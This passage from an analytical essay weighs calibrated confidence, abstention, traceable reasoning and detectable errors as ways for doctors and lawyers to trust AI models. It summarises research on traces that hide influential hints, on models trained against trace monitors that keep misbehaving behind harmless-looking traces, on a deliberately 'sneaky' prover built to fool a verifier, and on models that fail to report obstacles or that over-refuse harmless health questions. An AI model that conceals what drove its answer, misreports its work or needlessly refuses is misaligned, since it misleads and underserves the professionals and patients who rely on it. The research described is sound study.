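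A change of hospital or patient group breaks this assumption. For example, a vendor might calibrate the system on adult outpatients and then sell it to a children's hospital. If the model tends to give right diagnoses lower probabilities in children, more of those diagnoses will fall below the 15% cut-off, and the sets will miss the right one more than 10% of the time. The screen won't show this, so the hospital has to recalibrate the system on its own patients. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 95% of patients are of common types and 5% are of rarer types, a system could include the right diagnosis for 92% of the first group and only 52% of the second, and its overall rate would still be 90%.

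The guarantee also covers all answer sets taken together, so the error rate among single answers can be higher than *α*. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows this and corrects formulas in earlier papers. Suppose that a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions with *α* at 10%, so that about 100 sets miss the right answer. Suppose also that no set is empty and that 400 sets contain both "yes" and "no", which means they can't be wrong. All the errors are then among the 600 single answers, and their error rate is about 16.7%. A deployer that acts only on single answers needs to know this rate as well as *α*.

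### Reasons for not answering

An abstention rate can combine cases that need different responses. A model may be unable to answer reliably, for example because its training data included little about a rare disease. A question may lack a fact that anyone would need, such as the date of the injury when a lawyer asks whether the deadline for a claim has passed. Or the model may be able to answer but refuse because its developer's policy forbids answering. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in their survey of abstention, which considers the query, the model and human values.

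Refusing questions on policy grounds doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model refuses to tell a toxicologist what dose is lethal, it withholds an answer that was probably right. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues built 31,920 harmless health questions close to forbidden topics to measure how often models refuse them. A deployer that counts such refusals as caution will overestimate how well its model abstains when it is likely to be wrong.

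### How well current models abstain

The simplest tests remove information needed to answer a question and check whether the model abstains. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to delete key details from medical exam questions, and added an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 77.55% of the altered questions they labelled. The model abstained on only 13.16% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time.

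Machcha and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, because a model that abstained at random would have agreed with the annotators about 78% of the time. The reported percentages also fit a sample of just 49 questions with seven abstentions, so neither is precise. In the study's broader tests, which are more informative, larger models and step-by-step prompting brought little improvement, and turning on the thinking mode of Qwen models slightly reduced abstention.

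Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, on three sets of medical questions. They removed the right answer and put an option to abstain in its place. On difficult published cases, GPT-5.2's abstention rate depended heavily on the wording of that option:

| Wording of the option | GPT-5.2 abstained |
|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | about 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
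| "I need assistance" | 20% |

In the remaining cases, the model chose a wrong answer. Some preference for "None of the Above" is reasonable because it describes these questions most accurately. But a cautious model should still choose "I don't know" when the only other options are wrong diagnoses. A deployer can't rely on a threshold for abstaining that shifts this much when a few words change. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised abstention on average, but the rate still differed between wordings.

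Guo and colleagues also define a "humility deficit", the model's accuracy when the right answer is present minus its abstention rate when it is absent. The deficit generally grew with model size, but it can grow just because a model becomes more accurate, even if the model abstains as often as before.

Models may also do badly on these tests because they assume every multiple-choice question has a right answer, as in an exam. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) described abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences, but leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. The problem extends beyond choosing a diagnosis. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), models and physicians graded written clinical answers. The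 physicians abstained more as the questions became harder, while the two models that agreed with them most never abstained.

Newer models haven't clearly solved this. GPT-6 Sol, for example, got most of the unanswerable exam questions wrong. But nearly all of this evidence comes from altered exam questions. *When silence is safer*, a review of abstention in healthcare, found few benchmarks that use real medical scenarios.

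### Why models guess

Models may guess when unsure because developers grade them in a way that rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who bluff in exams. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

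OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives figures from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, that show how a scoreboard can rank the worse model higher. The last column is calculated from the others.

| | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

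*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. In February 2026 the researchers also tested a simple fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix. But when the researchers subtracted a point for each error, the fix raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

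The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can guess when errors aren't penalized and abstain when they are. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and to 1.5% when the prompt said that only right answers would earn credit. So a deployer can change how often a model abstains by telling it the penalty for errors.

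But telling the model isn't enough. When a right answer earned one point and an error lost nine, all four models scored below zero without the fix, while always abstaining would have scored zero. This scoring matches the earlier example, where a right answer saves a referral costing 1 and a wrong answer costs 9 more than a referral. At those costs, a deployer would have done better to refer every question. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, though, so errors are far more common on it than they would be in most professional work.

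These experiments show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not that the scores caused the models to guess. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored below o4-mini, so developers evidently don't always put accuracy scores first. Guo and colleagues instead attribute the guessing to training on human feedback, which rewards models for seeming helpful. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them by training models in different ways.

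### Asking for the missing fact

When a question leaves out a fact the model needs, asking for it is often better than abstaining, because the user may be able to supply it in seconds. Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of an antibiotic without giving the patient's kidney function, and the model has a 20% chance of error without that fact and a 2% chance with it. If an error counts as a loss of 10, a referral as 1 and a question as 0.1, the expected loss is 2 for answering at once, 1 for abstaining and referring, and 0.1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.3 for asking and then answering.

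Asking the user for a fact is worthwhile only if they can find it and it would change the answer or make it much more certain. If the model doesn't know how to treat a rare disease, more details about the patient may not help, and the model should pass the case to someone else. A model that asks too many questions will also annoy its users, as too many drug warnings do, and they may start typing whatever gets them to an answer.

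Most of these benchmarks can't show whether models are good at asking for missing information, because the only alternative they offer to answering is to abstain. For example, each altered question in *Knowing When to Abstain* lacks a detail that a doctor could probably have looked up, but the model could only pick a diagnosis or decline to answer.

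## The case for traceable reasoning

Surgeons have to tell patients why an operation is worth the risk, lawyers have to give judges authority for each point of law, and scientists have to show reviewers how the data lead to the conclusion. They can use a model's confidence figure to judge how far to trust its answer, and if the model abstains, they know to manage without one. But neither a confidence figure nor an abstention provides the justification they need. People who favour traceable reasoning therefore conclude that professionals can't adopt an answer unless they can inspect its grounds.

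Seeing a model's reasons also lets professionals use what only they know. Suppose a model is 85% confident that a patient's dizziness comes from a blood-pressure drug, but the doctor knows that the patient stopped taking it last month. The 85% doesn't show whether the model had that information. If the model lists "currently takes amlodipine" as a reason, the doctor can see that the answer depends on an out-of-date record and reject it, even if the 85% was well calibrated.

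The argument for traceable reasoning is too strong as a strict rule. Doctors act every day on laboratory results they can't check, and they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They rely on evidence that the test or drug works in patients like theirs, and professionals could trust a model that does one narrow task on the same kind of evidence. But they ask a general-purpose reasoning model questions that nobody has tested it on, and then its reasons may be all they have to judge its answer by.

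### Three kinds of traceability

People use "traceable" for three different things:

- A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer.
- An after-the-fact explanation is text that the model produces to justify an answer it has already reached.
- Provenance is a set of links from each claim in the answer to the source said to support it.

Suppose a doctor asks a model what dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, to give an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. She weighs 71 kg, and her creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.2 mg/dL. Under the US label, patients get half the usual 5 mg dose if they meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. She meets only one, so she should get the full dose. But an old clinic letter in her record mentions 2.5 mg, and the model recommends that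 dose.

| | What the doctor might see | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "The clinic letter has her on 2.5 mg, so that's probably right. She's over 80 and her kidneys aren't perfect." | How the model arrived at the dose, if the trace is accurate |
| Explanation | "The lower dose suits her because of her age and reduced kidney function." | Whether the argument holds up, if the doctor remembers the rule |
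| Provenance | Links to the label's dosing section and to her blood test | Whether the rule and the facts are as the model states them |

Only the trace shows the letter's influence. The explanation sounds sensible, and a doctor who has forgotten the 1.5 threshold would probably accept it. With the links, the doctor can check it in a minute or two, but they cover only the sources that the model cites. If the patient's record also held a newer blood test with a worse result, the links wouldn't lead the doctor to it. A link can also lead to a real source that doesn't support the claim, which has happened with legal citations.

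A trace or explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Faithfulness is different from correctness. For example, the trace in the table is faithful even though the dose is wrong.

### What the law asks for

American law makes a form of traceability a condition for exempting some medical software from regulation. Software that helps clinicians make decisions can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees, but a 2016 statute exempts software that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as records and guidelines, and it must support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. Fourth, the developer must intend clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that clinicians don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

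The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It isn't binding, but it sets out how the agency interprets the statute. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state who should use the software and for which patients;
- identify the information the software takes in;
- describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
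- show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient, including anything missing.

One of the agency's examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It meets the criterion because it identifies the practice guidelines it follows and shows how the patient's details match the conditions set out in those guidelines. Another program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because the clinician can't get the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

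These recommendations cover provenance and evidence that the software works. None of them includes a reasoning trace, so a model could display pages of reasoning and still fail the criterion. Software that fails it falls under the FDA's device rules but isn't banned.

Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, always fails the FDA's test of whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, because they are unlikely to have time. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. But the principle seems right, because reasons that nobody has time to read don't protect the patient.

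The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on the providers and deployers of systems that it classes as high-risk. As adopted, three of its articles bear on traceability:

- Article 13 (transparency) requires providers to make a system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations.
- Article 14 (human oversight) requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
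- Article 26 (deployers' duties) requires deployers to follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include helping judges to research and apply the law, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. The National Law Review lists medical devices in this second group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

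Some lighter duties already apply. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The Act's general transparency duties have mostly applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, but these cover matters such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. A law firm's own research assistant generally falls outside the high-risk list, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. For at least the next year, most European professionals will get only the traceability that their deployers request from vendors.

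### Testing whether a trace is faithful

Researchers can't directly observe why a model gave an answer, so they plant a cause and look for it in the trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual method:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint very probably caused the switch.
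4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint.

The best-known early result comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, models that are now long out of date. When given example questions whose right answer was always option A, the models began to favour A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In the same study, prompts that suggested a wrong answer lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. Newer models seem less prone to following a pattern in the position of the answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, using examples whose right answer was always option B. The models chose B wrongly at most 2% of the time.

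Open hints were much more effective. When the researchers added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, GPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Following such a hint can be reasonable, because a user who states the answer may well know it. But a doctor who later read the explanation would find a medical argument for the wrong option and, with two of the three models, almost certainly no mention of the hint.

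Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to quote the part of the question that each reasoning step relied on. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer, which they take as likely evidence that many steps were not the real reasons for it. This is weak evidence, because a diagnosis that rests on five findings should survive the loss of one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a similar objection, that the test can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information found elsewhere.

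Those results concern explanations written for the user. Reasoning traces generally do better, but the figures vary widely even for one model. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1's traces acknowledged the hint 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful* (2025), by Chua and Evans, put DeepSeek-R1 at 59%, against 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the difference from Chen's figure is due to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model. A vendor's faithfulness score therefore means little unless the deployer knows which hints the vendor used and how it counted acknowledgements.

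Young's test is the broadest of these. It covered 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A Claude model judged that 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models weren't consistently more faithful. Young also scored the same cases with a looser method, which counted a trace as faithful if it contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

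| Hint | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by the looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

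The professor hint shows why the definition matters. The Claude judge had to assess whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer, and a mention alone wasn't enough. A trace can include the professor's opinion and a statement that the model will solve the problem independently, yet still end with the professor's answer. A reader would then think the model had considered the opinion and set it aside.

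The first two hints are also the most similar to what a model sees in professional use. Doctors tell the model what they suspect, and medical records contain many earlier opinions. By the stricter count, influences of this kind were the least likely to be acknowledged in the traces.

### What users actually see

Leading providers usually show users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the raw text. Young could study full traces because open-weight models expose them. A summary is also generated text, and it can omit a hint that the trace mentions or a step where the model went wrong. The published rates for traces therefore don't apply to the summaries a doctor sees in a commercial product.

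Information is lost between the trace and the answer, so someone who reads only the answer can miss the hint's influence. In a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. But the prompt asked for exactly one option, so the answers may simply have been too short to mention the hint.

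A full trace could also mislead if the model settled on an answer early and then kept generating reasoning as if it hadn't. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activations which found that some models do this.

### The argument that a trace is not an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against treating traces as explanations ("chain of thought" is the technical name for step-by-step reasoning text). They argue that a trace is faithful only if its steps are sound, the steps are causally relevant (changing one would change the conclusion), and the trace is complete (it discloses everything that mattered to the answer).

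Reasoning traces fail all three. Besides the hint experiments, Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without mentioning the change. The 13 must have come from something other than the written steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

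Barez and colleagues attribute the problem to how these models work. A language model computes along many paths at once, but a reasoning trace is a single line of text, so it can include only some of what happened. Several paths may lead to the same answer, which is why deleting a step from the trace often doesn't change it. Barez and colleagues doubt that training will solve this. Attempts to train models to write faithful traces have only partly succeeded, and when developers rewarded models for harmless-looking traces, the models learned to produce them while still misbehaving.

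They also found the mistake is common. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 presented it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers. They recommend continuing to use traces for communication, but not accepting them as explanations without separate tests of what caused the answer.

That conclusion seems right, but the evidence against reasoning traces is weaker than it looks. The addition example concerns an explanation given after the answer. The point about parallel paths applies best to questions that a model can answer without writing anything down. In a long calculation, the model has to write out intermediate results and use them later, so its answer must depend at least partly on the trace. Hint experiments require little written reasoning because the hint supplies the answer.

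Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability*, reply that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. To test this, they separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to question *x* after trace *c*. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint, and *c*ₕ the trace that the model wrote when it saw the hint. Then, averaged over questions,

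direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

effect through the trace = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

In the second line of evidence, researchers remove the hint but keep the trace it led to. Zaman and Srivastava looked at traces that never acknowledged the hint. With the professor hint, the effect through the trace was above zero for all three small models in their main experiment, so even these traces helped produce the hinted answer. Results were mixed for Qwen-3-32B, the only reasoning model they tested.

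The researchers also generated many traces for each question. With the professor hint, one small model had close to a 90% chance of acknowledging the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They interpret this as a sign that single traces leave things out for lack of space. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference with subtler hints. A doctor reads only one trace, so these results don't help much in judging whether the old clinic letter influenced this dose.

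### When an unfaithful trace is still useful

An unfaithful trace may still contain a good argument, just as a mathematical proof is valid however its author found it. Suppose the model had recommended the full dose of apixaban only because another letter mentioned 5 mg, but had then written that the patient meets the age condition but not the weight or creatinine conditions, and so doesn't qualify for the lower dose. The doctor could confirm each step from the label and the record, and the conclusion follows from those steps, so it wouldn't matter how the model actually arrived at its answer.

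This defence works when the reader can check each step without relying on the model and the steps together are enough to settle the conclusion. Many dosing rules, filing deadlines, calculations and formal proofs meet both conditions. So does a data analysis, if the model supplies code that the scientist can run and read. For these tasks, a deployer should care more about clear steps and good links than about faithfulness. The defence also assumes that someone checks the steps, which researchers have tested in experiments with readers of traces.

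Checking each step of a model's reasoning fails when the conclusion depends on weighing evidence or on what the model left out. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a non-compete clause is enforceable and mentions that the client hopes it isn't. The model cites five cases in which courts struck down similar clauses and omits eight in which courts upheld them. All five cases are real and the model describes them accurately, so the lawyer who checks every step finds no mistake. Only a faithful trace of the model's reasoning would show the lawyer that the client's hopes influenced the selection. The same problem arises with difficult diagnoses, literature reviews and forecasts.

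A deployer can also infer little about a model's next answer from a sound argument for this one. Barez and colleagues warn that useful-looking explanations can hide systematic bias. For example, a model might recommend less pain relief for some ethnic groups and still give a respectable medical argument each time. A hospital can check for this without reading any traces by adapting the hint experiment. It would change the recorded ethnicity in several hundred cases, run the model again and count how many recommendations change.

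## The case for errors that users can detect

If a model recommends the wrong dose of a blood thinner, the error can harm the patient only if the doctor doesn't notice it before signing the prescription. People who favour detectable errors therefore judge a system by how many of its mistakes its users miss, and by how much work it takes to catch the rest. On this view, a less accurate model can be safer if its users miss fewer of its mistakes.

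### The cost of missed errors

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *d* the chance that the user detects an error, *L* the loss from an error that the user misses, and *v* the cost of checking an answer. The expected loss per answer is

*e*(1 − *d*)*L* + *v*.

Here are two systems that a hospital or law firm might choose between:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Share of errors that users catch | 20% | 80% |
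| Errors caught per 100 answers | 1 | 8 |
| Errors missed per 100 answers | 4 | 2 |

System B makes twice as many errors as System A, but only half as many go undetected. If checking takes the same work for both, B is better, although a buyer who compared only their accuracy would pick A. A is better when the extra work of checking an answer from B exceeds 0.04*L* − 0.02*L* = 0.02*L*. For example, if a missed error takes ten hours to put right, B is better as long as each of its answers takes less than 12 extra minutes to check.

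The formula leaves out the time spent correcting the errors that users catch. If each correction takes an hour, B's seven extra corrections per 100 answers add 4.2 minutes per answer, which cuts the 12 minutes to 7.8. The formula also leaves out under-reliance, because someone who rejects every answer has a *d* of 100%.

Checking saves an average of *edL* per answer. With a ten-hour loss, that is 48 minutes for System B but only 6 minutes for System A. A professional who skips a ten-minute check of System A's answers isn't necessarily careless, because the check catches too few errors to save more time than it takes.

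*d* depends on the user as well as the model, so a vendor can't measure it once and publish it on a data sheet. A pharmacist with the drug label open will catch a wrong dose that a tired junior doctor misses.

### What makes an error detectable

Being able to check a model's answer helps most when checking takes less work than producing the answer. A lawyer might need an afternoon to find the clause in a 300-page contract that allows early termination, but can read it in a minute if the model gives the clause number. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares such tasks to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take an exhaustive search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection.

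Users may be able to easily check only one of the possible answers. If the model reports that the contract has no termination clause, the lawyer has to read all 300 pages to be sure. Similarly, Fok and Weld note that a proposed route through a maze is clearly wrong if it runs through a wall, but that this doesn't prove the maze has no way out.

Errors are also easier to find in small, separate claims. "Kidney function has been stable" is hard to check at a glance, but "Creatinine was 1.1 in March, 1.2 in June and 1.2 in September" gives the doctor three numbers to compare with the record. The doctor can skip any that don't affect the decision.

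Users have to compare the model's answer with something unlikely to share its mistake. Another model trained on much the same text may repeat the error, so a blood test, a statute or the raw data is a better check. Citation checks in law and machine-checked proofs in mathematics depend on this independence.

A wrong answer should not look more reliable than it is. A novice's mistakes often come with clues, such as hesitant wording or the wrong units, that a language model's fluent mistakes often lack. A reader who relies on such clues will miss errors that would have been obvious in a student's work.

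### Explanations that allow checking

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions, though they accept that faithful explanations may help developers debug a model or predict how well it will generalise. Their argument defends an unfaithful trace whose steps the reader can check, but it also implies that even a perfectly faithful trace is of little use to a doctor who can't use it to confirm the conclusion.

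Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies, in which people received advice from an AI with some form of explanation. In eight of the tasks, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In three of those eight, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. In the other five, the explanation seemed to make the difference, and these were the only tasks of the 29 in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Most of the unsuccessful explanations highlighted the words or facts that had most influenced the AI, which does little to help the user judge whether the answer is right.

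Fok and Weld's thesis fits the earlier results almost too well. They decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, of two studies that used written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts, they counted only the one with interactive rationales as allowing verification. The studies also predate today's reasoning models. But the thesis explains why so many explanations had failed, and researchers can test it by changing how easy an explanation is to check.

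*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of that kind. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, the explanations didn't do this. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

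In the first experiment, 340 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Half of the participants saw only the suggestion. The others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

Without the highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route made no notable difference on easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance, or on medium ones, but on the hardest mazes, which used a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-reliance. In later experiments, explanations helped more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for being right.

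This result supports the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, but the study's conditions were close to ideal for explanations. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, and participants needed no expertise to see it. A reasoning model, however, can give a wrong diagnosis without any visibly wrong step. In a hospital, the doctor also spends the time checking while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed error, so even a doctor who weighs the two sensibly may check too little.

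### When errors are rare

A critic might object that *d* isn't fixed, because people may get worse at spotting errors as a model improves and its errors become rarer. Psychologists have measured a similar effect, called the low-prevalence effect, in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

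Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during normal work, where cancer is rare, than in that session. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the usual rate in North American screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

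The effect is also hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. A deployer could try something similar by planting known errors in a model's output, though *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening was no better at catching cancers than screening each image twice.

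Still, rarer errors are usually an improvement. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed about 3.5 targets per 100 images when targets were common and only 0.3 when they were rare. An upgrade does harm only if the fall in detection outweighs the fall in errors. If an upgrade halved System B's error rate to 5% and detection fell from 80% to 20%, B would match System A and let through twice as many errors as before. Detection fell much less in Wolfe's experiment, from 93% to 70%, even though targets became fifty times rarer. If an upgrade cut B's error rate to 1%, fewer errors would get through than before even if users caught none of them.

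The effect matters more for how a deployer measures *d*. If a hospital tests its doctors on answers of which half are wrong, it will probably overestimate how many of the model's errors they catch on an ordinary day. The test should contain errors about as often as the model makes them, which requires many more answers and makes the test more expensive.

People may also be less likely to miss rare errors when they check an answer against a source than when they scan an image. A lawyer who actually compares a quotation with the judgment will see a mismatch, however rare mismatches are. The visual search experiments didn't test this kind of checking. The bigger risk is probably that the lawyer stops comparing after a hundred accurate quotations.

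### When checking costs more than doing the work

Some answers take as long to check as to produce. To be sure that a summary of a lease leaves out nothing important, a lawyer has to read the lease, and could have written the summary while reading it. The lawyer then either saves no time by using the model or doesn't check properly.

But the comparison should include the professional's own mistakes as well as the time. Say a task takes 30 minutes by hand, the professional gets it wrong 3% of the time, and a missed error again adds ten hours. Working alone then takes an average of 30 + 0.03 × 600 = 48 minutes. Using System B with a 20-minute check takes an average of 34.4 minutes, made up of 20 for checking, 12 for missed errors and 2.4 for redoing the wrong answers that the professional catches. Working alone would be faster only if the professional's own error rate were below about 0.7%.

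So a time-consuming check can be worthwhile, but this example assumes it catches 80% of the errors. If the only way to reach that figure is to do the whole task independently, the model provides a second opinion but saves no labour. A deployer might still want that for a cancer diagnosis, but not for routine correspondence.

Fok and Weld concede that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the model gives. A doctor may have to wait years to learn whether a prognosis was right. For such questions, making errors easier to detect helps little, and a deployer has more reason to want a model that gives good probabilities or abstains.

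### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can reduce the cost of checking by training models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. One model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Training alternated between the two:

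1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds and the known answers.
2. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earned the most reward for right solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned the most for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. They trained the verifier again with the new solutions included, so that it had to learn to catch subtler errors.

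Kirchner and colleagues aimed only to approximate the ideal result, which would be both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it. In the loss formula, soundness means that *d* is 100% for errors designed to deceive.

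Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People who had limited time to check a solution got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. So a small model can stand in for a human checker during training, at least on easy maths.

When the researchers rewarded the prover only for right answers, it became more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions were hard for people to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Under the loss formula, a deployer should accept lower accuracy if the share of errors that users detect rises enough, just as it might choose System B over System A.

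The method also needs problems with known answers, which are harder to find in medicine and law than in grade-school maths. Professionals also need to catch the errors that the helpful model still makes. Testing people on the sneaky prover's errors doesn't show how well they can do this, because the helpful model's errors may look quite different from those a model has learned to disguise.

In November 2026, OpenAI's models still weren't reliably giving users what they needed to check the work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published that month, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the same finding from the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, which compares them with GPT-6 Astra.

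### Errors of omission

When a model leaves something out, such as a recent blood test, the user has nothing on the page to check. This is a serious objection to relying on users to detect errors, and it matters more now that models often work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools before they report back.

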